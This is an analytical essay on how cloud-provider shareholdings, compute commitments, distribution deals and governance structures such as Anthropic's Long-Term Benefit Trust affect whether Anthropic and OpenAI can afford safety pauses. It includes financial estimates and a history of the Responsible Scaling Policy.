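# How dependence on cloud companies affects the safety leverage of Anthropic and OpenAI

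## The argument for having a safety-minded lab at the frontier

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Each is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Their purposes sound alike. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes both OpenAI's charter ("Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity") and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which commits the company to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

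Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have reached the frontier on its own machines. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of customers takes more chips again. Few companies own computing centres of that size. The main ones are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest computing centres and rent them out. The hyperscalers have also supplied money. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI. All three also build or sell AI that competes with the labs' products. An independent lab is a frontier developer that no hyperscaler owns outright, though hyperscalers may hold shares in it. Anthropic and OpenAI are the chief examples. Google DeepMind is not one, because it belongs to Google. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading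 of the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

Anthropic's leaders build AI even though they think it could do catastrophic harm. They argue that a careful developer gains safety leverage, meaning the power to make AI development safer. A lab can refuse or delay something even though doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It can set an example that rivals copy. It can also influence law, for instance by showing legislators that a rule is workable because the lab already follows it.

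OpenAI has its own versions of this argument. Its charter, as Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) summarises it, includes an "assist clause", a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead if the race to human-level AI reaches its late stage. Doing so would clearly put safety ahead of OpenAI's own competitive position, though nobody has yet had occasion to invoke the clause. More recently, OpenAI has emphasised law, arguing in a June 2026 report covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic has made the fuller case for what one company can do by example, so its version is the one to test.

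### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the idea a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how this works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so companies competing for those people have to match the practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. For example, when a recruit accepts an offer because of a particular practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so.

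Amodei uses the phrase to mean that total risk is lower with Anthropic than it would be without the company. He also rejects the common reading that it means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Influence requires being at the frontier.
2. Rivals copy good safety practice.
3. The gain from copying exceeds the harm of adding a competitor.
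4. The lab stays free to act on its safety judgement when that is expensive.

Amodei argues only that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and says it still works "to some extent" for one that is behind. That seems right, because studying how the most capable models misbehave requires having such models, and companies care more about losing recruits to a serious competitor than to a minor one. Still, academics and nonprofits influence lawmakers without training any models. How close to the frontier a lab must stay matters a good deal, because each step closer requires buying more computing power.

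### What rivals and lawmakers copied

The best example of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL).

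When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version, it credited the original with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters like the ones Anthropic had developed for ASL-3 to block bioweapons questions. Later, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act began to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

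The events did happen in that order, but the causal claim is Anthropic's own, and it probably overstates the company's influence somewhat. In the autumn of 2023 the British government was asking the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, so some of this convergence would likely have happened anyway. Having a worked example must have made it easier, but it is hard to say more than that.

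The practice of writing down and publishing thresholds and safeguards spread, but agreement about when a model has become dangerous did not. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and rivals and ask them to act too, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were out before the trials ended. The promise to stop when safeguards fall behind also did not spread in any form that Anthropic felt able to rely on, as the company's later revisions show.

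Anthropic reports that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but it doubts that this will hold at higher levels. So the evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes almost entirely from practices that were fairly easy to copy, and we can infer little from it about whether they would adopt one that delayed them by months.

Anthropic's own goals imply that a lab's example is not enough to make AI safety universal. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures progress against five goals, one of which is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page describes this goal as safe practices that industry norms sustain and regulation enforces. In the report's foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, separates the areas where the company controls outcomes from those where it can succeed only through others.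 She also writes that safe AI is not "a competitive differentiator", which seems at odds with Dario Amodei's hope that companies will compete on safety. The two views are compatible if competition is meant to make safe practice universal, but then a lab's lead in safety is supposed to disappear as the strategy succeeds.

### How the promise to pause changed

The 2023 policy provided for a pause, meaning a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models for safety reasons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate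 safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide list on its own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had earlier presented some items on that list as its own commitments.

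What Anthropic now undertakes alone is mostly to maintain existing protections and to report:

- It will keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3.
- Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks.
- If its case for going ahead leans heavily on rivals being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees without a financial stake, who elect a majority of the board) must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.
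- Once its models can automate AI research, and if the public report leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest must see the fuller version and publish a judgement.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, though these are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, where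 Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. In that case it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, in language it clarified in April 2026.

Anthropic's reason for changing its safety pledge is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others go on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promise was never as firm as people thought, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) describes the change as a sign of the pressure to make money and beat the competition. These accounts are compatible, since a collective action problem among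 companies is largely competitive pressure as described by one of the competitors. Anthropic's explanation implies that two and a half years of setting an example had not made it confident that rivals would stop if it did.

### Whether an extra competitor did harm

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Some critics in the AI safety community go much further and call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". They trace the acceleration to before Anthropic existed, when several of the founders worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed how much scale alone could improve the technology. These founders then left, Amodei partly because he was concerned that OpenAI was putting speed and commerce ahead of safety, and started another company that needed investors, products and ever larger models. The critics add that the safety motive made this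 easier by attracting people who would have hesitated to join an ordinary AI company.

One reply to these critics is that Anthropic, though an extra competitor, has governance that can restrain it. Trustees without a financial stake elect a majority of its board, and Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion to weigh the mission against profit. However, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Sceptics add that the trustees' formal power may matter little if they defer to management. Some of these sceptics still consider Anthropic the best-run company of its kind, though they think the standard is low. Even a perfect board would not answer the critics' objection that dangerous systems will arrive sooner.

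A reply to the concern about speed has to rely on Amodei's argument that when many actors can build powerful AI, removing one changes the pace only a little, while how each of them builds it matters a lot. This argument is more persuasive for 2026 than for 2021, when only a handful of organisations were training frontier models and adding one made a large difference. But Anthropic is no longer just another entrant, which counts against the argument. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

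The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top. Four months later, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) noted, the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The two judgements are compatible, because the most careful company in a race can still make the others move faster. Nobody has measured the gain from copied safeguards and the harm from lost time on a common scale, so the claim that the gain is larger remains a judgement call.

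### Whether the lab can afford its own judgement

Anthropic has some record of accepting losses for its choices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts how it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation and put off customers however the litigation ends. The loss was real, but Anthropic was refusing a customer,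 and a lab can usually survive losing one.

Anthropic's delays to its own work test this argument more directly. On November 30, 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model (the long first stage, which uses the most computing power) by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point if the gaps are that small. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for such waits, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors to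 keep pace. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic chose the length of both delays itself, and Amodei said no safety incident had forced it to act.

Anthropic has given investors a cautious version of this argument. It tells them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the filing leaves the company wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test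 will come if public benefit "becomes costly".

Dependence on hyperscalers matters mostly because it affects whether a lab can act on its safety judgement when that is expensive. The dependence follows from wanting to be at the frontier, which requires the hyperscalers' computing power. It makes little difference to whether labs copy each other's safety policies, since OpenAI could imitate Anthropic's 2023 policy no matter who owned the chips that ran Claude. It has some effect on the harm of adding a competitor, because a lab's payments help to fund companies that build rival models. If a supply contract has a minimum commitment, the lab must pay that sum over the contract's life even if it uses less computing power, so a lab that pauses loses income while its bills continue. The company it has to pay may also be its shareholder and its competitor. Under the RSP, the officer in charge of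 the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it. That review could catch a clause that forbids a safeguard, but it would do much less about a contract with acceptable terms that is so large the lab could not afford a long pause.

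## What cloud companies hold over Anthropic and OpenAI

A cloud company can gain a hold over a lab by owning shares in it, selling it computing power under contracts with minimum commitments, promising it more money if certain conditions are met, or controlling a route by which the lab reaches customers. Anthropic's case is easier to work through than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish many of its terms with cloud companies to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

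### Shares

After the sale, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, according to the final prospectus figures in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Microsoft, also a shareholder, bought more stock alongside the public offering, as did Google and five chip companies. The seven companies' purchases totaled about $26.0 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N stock. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this class has no vote except where the law requires one, so neither company can vote for a faster release schedule or against a pause. But both gain when Anthropic's value rises. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its holding in the first quarter of 2026. Such gains probably make a shareholder prefer growth to delay, but they also make it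 reluctant to damage the company.

Amazon's stake appears to exceed the 12% ownership cap in its agreements with Anthropic (Google's cap is 14.99%). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that each investor can waive its own cap. Before the share sale, Amazon also held $6.2 billion of interest-free convertible notes that the cap had kept from turning into shares. These notes converted when Anthropic went public, so Amazon presumably waived the cap, or else the contract counts ownership differently from the prospectus. Google is still below its cap. Its agreement allowed part of its November purchase to become a note if the shares would have taken it over the cap, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because the investor can lift the cap, it mostly protects the investor, for instance from regulatory attention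 to a bigger stake, and Anthropic can't rely on it to keep a supplier's stake small.

### Minimum commitments

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes these figures from the amended filing of November 2 and adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. The Microsoft and Google contracts run into 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036. Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrived, but it can end the contracts themselves only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, so deciding to slow down for safety reasons would not release it.

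These contracts give a supplier the right to payment. As far as the published terms show, they don't let it make Anthropic train or release anything, and Amazon collects its minimum even if the chips sit idle. In that respect, a minimum commitment makes the supplier fairly indifferent to a pause, as long as it expects the lab to stay solvent. The pressure to keep going comes from the lab's own need to cover the payments. Amazon's minimum is about six times what it had invested, which was $18 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

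The three minimums equal a little under a third of Anthropic's total commitments. Much of the rest is for leased chips and for capacity from newer suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total has grown since the first version of the prospectus, from $895.4 billion on November 2 to $900.9 billion in the amendment of November 10.

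One of those newer suppliers, SpaceXAI, can stop supplying Anthropic, which gives it a stronger hold than billing alone would. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor, and it rents Anthropic capacity that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once it is all in place. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that this right begins before much of the replacement capacity arrives. So for part of 2027 a rival will be able to withdraw a large block of Anthropic's computing power, though it would lose a very large customer by doing so.

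### Conditions on further financing

In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. Access depends on both conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies and its revenue over the preceding twelve months. If revenue falls short of the targets, Google can defer the money tied to them. Google's November purchase of about $10 billion in shares counted toward the commitment, leaving $10 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives $30 billion as the amount Google can tie to revenue, while Zinner reports $20 billion from the prospectus.

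Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity arrives under its commercial agreements with Anthropic. AMD, which makes AI chips, has a similar, smaller arrangement.

The revenue targets are the clearest case where a supplier's funding depends on how fast the lab grows. If a pause cut into sales, Google could withhold money just when Anthropic needed it. But Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, so Google has never had grounds to do this. The money also matters less than it used to, because the $25 billion that Google and Amazon could still provide is about a tenth of what Anthropic has after going public.

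### Access to customers

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's online marketplaces, where they already buy other software. The marketplace bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 47% in 2025. Their share was 48% in the first half of 2026 but 44% over the first nine months, which implies roughly 40% in the third quarter.

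A marketplace owner could raise its fees, favour its own models (Google sells Gemini alongside Claude) or, in the extreme, stop offering Claude. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Losing a marketplace would hurt Anthropic sooner than losing a shareholder, because revenue would drop at once while its bills stayed the same. Some customers would switch to buying directly from Anthropic, but nobody knows how many or how quickly. The cloud company would also lose fees and annoy its own customers, and none of the three is known to have threatened to drop Claude over a safety decision.

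### Whether Anthropic can afford a pause

This may soon become a practical matter for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to delay in certain circumstances once AI greatly speeds up AI progress. In November, it told investors that it "may imminently" meet the policy's definition of such a speedup, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

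On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic kept an estimated $117 billion from the November share sales after fees. Together, these amounts come to about $249 billion. Commitments of $70.7 billion fall due in the year from September 30.

In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $0.6 billion, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Computing cost $9.9 billion, and everything else cost about $7.7 billion.

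This estimate assumes that during the pause Anthropic keeps selling its existing models, keeps its staff, cancels no contracts and raises no new money, and that the commitments cover all its computing costs. The yearly shortfall is the commitments plus other costs, minus revenue. Dividing $249 billion by that shortfall gives the time until the money runs out.

| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue halves at once |
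|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $68.0bn | $34.0bn |
| Costs other than computing | $30.8bn | $30.8bn |
| Commitments due | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| Shortfall | $33.5bn | $67.5bn |
| Money lasts, if the yearly bill never rises | 7.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Money lasts, if the bill rises as scheduled | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |

The last row is more realistic. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. If the amount left after the first year is spread evenly, which is a simplification, the bill is about $117 billion a year.

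About $2 billion of the third quarter's other costs was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, and leaving it out adds a few months to these results. Cancelling contracts would help more, but not quickly. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is for arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), but Cape Fear Advisors note that only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the first year. In the other direction, the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

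Anthropic can afford a pause of several months. Six months at half its current revenue would use up about $34 billion, or roughly a seventh of its money. A three-year pause looks unaffordable unless suppliers renegotiate or investors fund it.

This probably understates the pressure, which can start long before a company runs out of cash. Even without a pause, Anthropic would spend far more than it earns if revenue stayed flat, so its plans depend on growth, as it tells investors. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that these commitments are long, while most customers can leave at short notice. At the end of September, customers had committed by contract to only $13.8 billion of future revenue. A fall in the share price would also make it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in stock.

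Amodei's defence, from December 2025, is that a lab has to order capacity years before it knows the demand, and that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. This is a sensible precaution against a weak market and would also leave some financial room for a pause. But a long voluntary pause could easily push growth below that scenario, and the same financial room has to cover both weak demand and a pause.

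### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

OpenAI at first depended much more heavily on a single cloud company. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider for years, and until October 2025 it had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going elsewhere. That month the two companies announced a new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal and was left with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. In return, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

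Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's technology, while Amazon and Google are not known to have similar rights to Anthropic's. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work). If OpenAI paused releases, Microsoft could keep building products with the models it already had, and its licence might extend to a finished model that OpenAI was holding back. The announcement attaches "appropriate safety guardrails" to the rights over post-AGI models but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with others.

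The October 2025 terms still required OpenAI to sell software developers access to its models only through Azure. The companies removed that restriction when they revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI has meanwhile spread its purchases across several suppliers. It has a contract with Oracle reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, and large contracts with Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. Having more suppliers prevents any single one from cutting OpenAI off from computing power, but it does little for OpenAI's ability to pause, because each new contract adds to its bills.

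### What the Federal Trade Commission found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is the best outside evidence on contract terms that companies do not normally publish. The FTC, which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to demand documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

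The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the labs and, in some cases, part of the labs' revenue. They also had some rights to consultation and control, and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large portion of the money on the investor's own cloud services, so much of each investment came back as sales. The partnerships also gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get.

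The staff worried that such terms could make it costly for a lab to change suppliers and could deprive other developers of computing power and talent. They described what the contracts allowed and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Their concern was competition, so they did not examine whether a cloud company had ever used a consultation or control right to influence a safety decision. Since then, OpenAI's exclusivity has ended and the spending commitments have become much larger.

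### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the US government came close to turning Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies against it, in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute began in January, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27, that Anthropic refused on February 26, and that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3.

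Anthropic risked losing much more than its $200 million contract with the department. When the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to Anthropic and sell Claude, are all defence contractors. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced each of them to either stop doing both or give up its business with the Pentagon.

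The formal order was narrower. It covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, so the cloud companies could still do other business with Anthropic. All three said in March that they would keep offering Claude to customers for non-defence work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

This is encouraging for Anthropic, since its suppliers had a plausible excuse to drop it or press it to give way, and at least publicly they did neither. Their shares and contracts meant they would lose a lot if Anthropic collapsed, so they depended on it too. But because the order was narrower, they gave up fairly little by standing by Anthropic. That makes it hard to infer what they would have done if they had been forced to choose, or what they would do if Anthropic took a safety decision that hurt their own business.

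Sources disagree about whether the litigation is over, probably because the August ruling for Anthropic and the September ruling against it came in separate cases. The department relied on two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation". That judgment ended the case in the district court. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, accepting that Claude's continued use in the department's systems, including by contractors, posed a security risk that the law covers. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) notes that the two rulings have different legal bases. The San Francisco ruling therefore does not cancel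 the Washington one, and Anthropic wants the Washington case reheard.

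## Who has the final say at Anthropic and OpenAI

Formal control is the power to appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive or block a release, and a company's charter and contracts determine who has it. Practical control belongs to whoever would get their way in a dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

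Cloud companies have very little formal control over either lab. If they sway a safety decision, they will probably do it through their contracts, or through founders, staff and other shareholders who lose money when the lab slows down. Their influence therefore depends heavily on whether people with no financial stake in the lab can overrule those who have one.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

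Like directors of any public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic's directors must balance several interests, but the law does not say how much weight each gets. The board could defend either holding back a model for a year or releasing it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, so other members of the public can't use the duty to force a pause. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. PBC status mostly permits directors to put safety first rather than requiring it, and whether they do depends on who appoints them.

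That depends on five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes on the front of its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
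| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats, three of which are filled by the general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, and selling more stock doesn't dilute their share, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. The Trust elects the other four directors. Zinner notes that one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the Trust may not be entirely free to choose its majority.

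Most of the founders must agree to use their share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that otherwise, the share's votes follow the way Class A holders voted. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

If the founders and the Trust both want a pause, no investor can vote it down. Even if Amazon or Google sold its stock to an unaffiliated buyer, which would convert the stock into voting Class A shares, the buyer couldn't outvote the founders. This is an achievement for a company that has raised so much money from its suppliers. But it is much less clear that the Trust could impose a pause the founders didn't want.

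### Who controls the Trust

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. According to Anthropic, they choose successors "in consultation with" the company. In practice they must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts Anthropic because the Trust controls the board.

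Notice and consultation do not amount to a veto. Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, but their independence still has limits. One trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to stop the hope of a senior post from influencing trustees. A waiting period before they could join the company would be an easy fix.

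Who can change or abolish the Trust matters more. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers, calls the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment" and describes how the company could amend it. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or with shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

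Anthropic's charter offers no separate way to override the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter in force shortly before the share sale and found that converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of shareholders. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, according to Rijo. The 2023 description may not match the agreement's current terms, because the share sale gave votes to new groups.

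### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety commitments of AI companies, argued that the Trust might have no real power. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, but it had published neither the Trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority required. If a few big investors could reach it, they could strip the Trust of its powers the first time it did something they disliked. They might never need to, since trustees who knew this could avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman added that publishing the details would do Anthropic little harm unless they were embarrassing, so its silence was some evidence that the Trust was weak.

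This argument depended on what the public could not rule out, and later disclosures ruled out much of that. Anthropic said in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's shares would not count towards any supermajority because they carried no votes. Stein-Perlman also became less worried about a clause that let long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement, after hearing that this was a normal feature of Delaware law that mattered only if trustees broke the rules, but had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. The agreement is now on file, so the argument from secrecy is much weaker.

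There is still a concern that somebody can override the trustees. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now do so if they act together. This probably explains why Anthropic created Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few protected matters but no money. Employees who join a competitor lose the stock.

This protects against cloud companies' influence much better than the arrangement Stein-Perlman feared, because Amazon cannot threaten the trustees with abolition. But founders and employees still care about money. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens their personal motive to keep the share price high, but a founder who plans to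 donate $17 billion in equity may still care a great deal about the price.

If the trustees thought the next model was too dangerous to train and the founders disagreed, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three, order a delay and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. The founders would then have to win over enough employees to overrule the Trust. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so the founders might well fail. But employees also own stock, trust their colleagues and naturally believe their company is more careful than its rivals. Whom they would support is the main uncertainty about who controls Anthropic in practice.

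### Slow appointments and the Trust as a backstop

The Trust was slow to use the powers it clearly had. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left in December 2023 and April 2024, and their seats were still empty months later. The Trust appointed its first board member, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Under the schedule Anthropic described that year, the Trust would be entitled to fill three of the board's then five seats by November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees were a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later.

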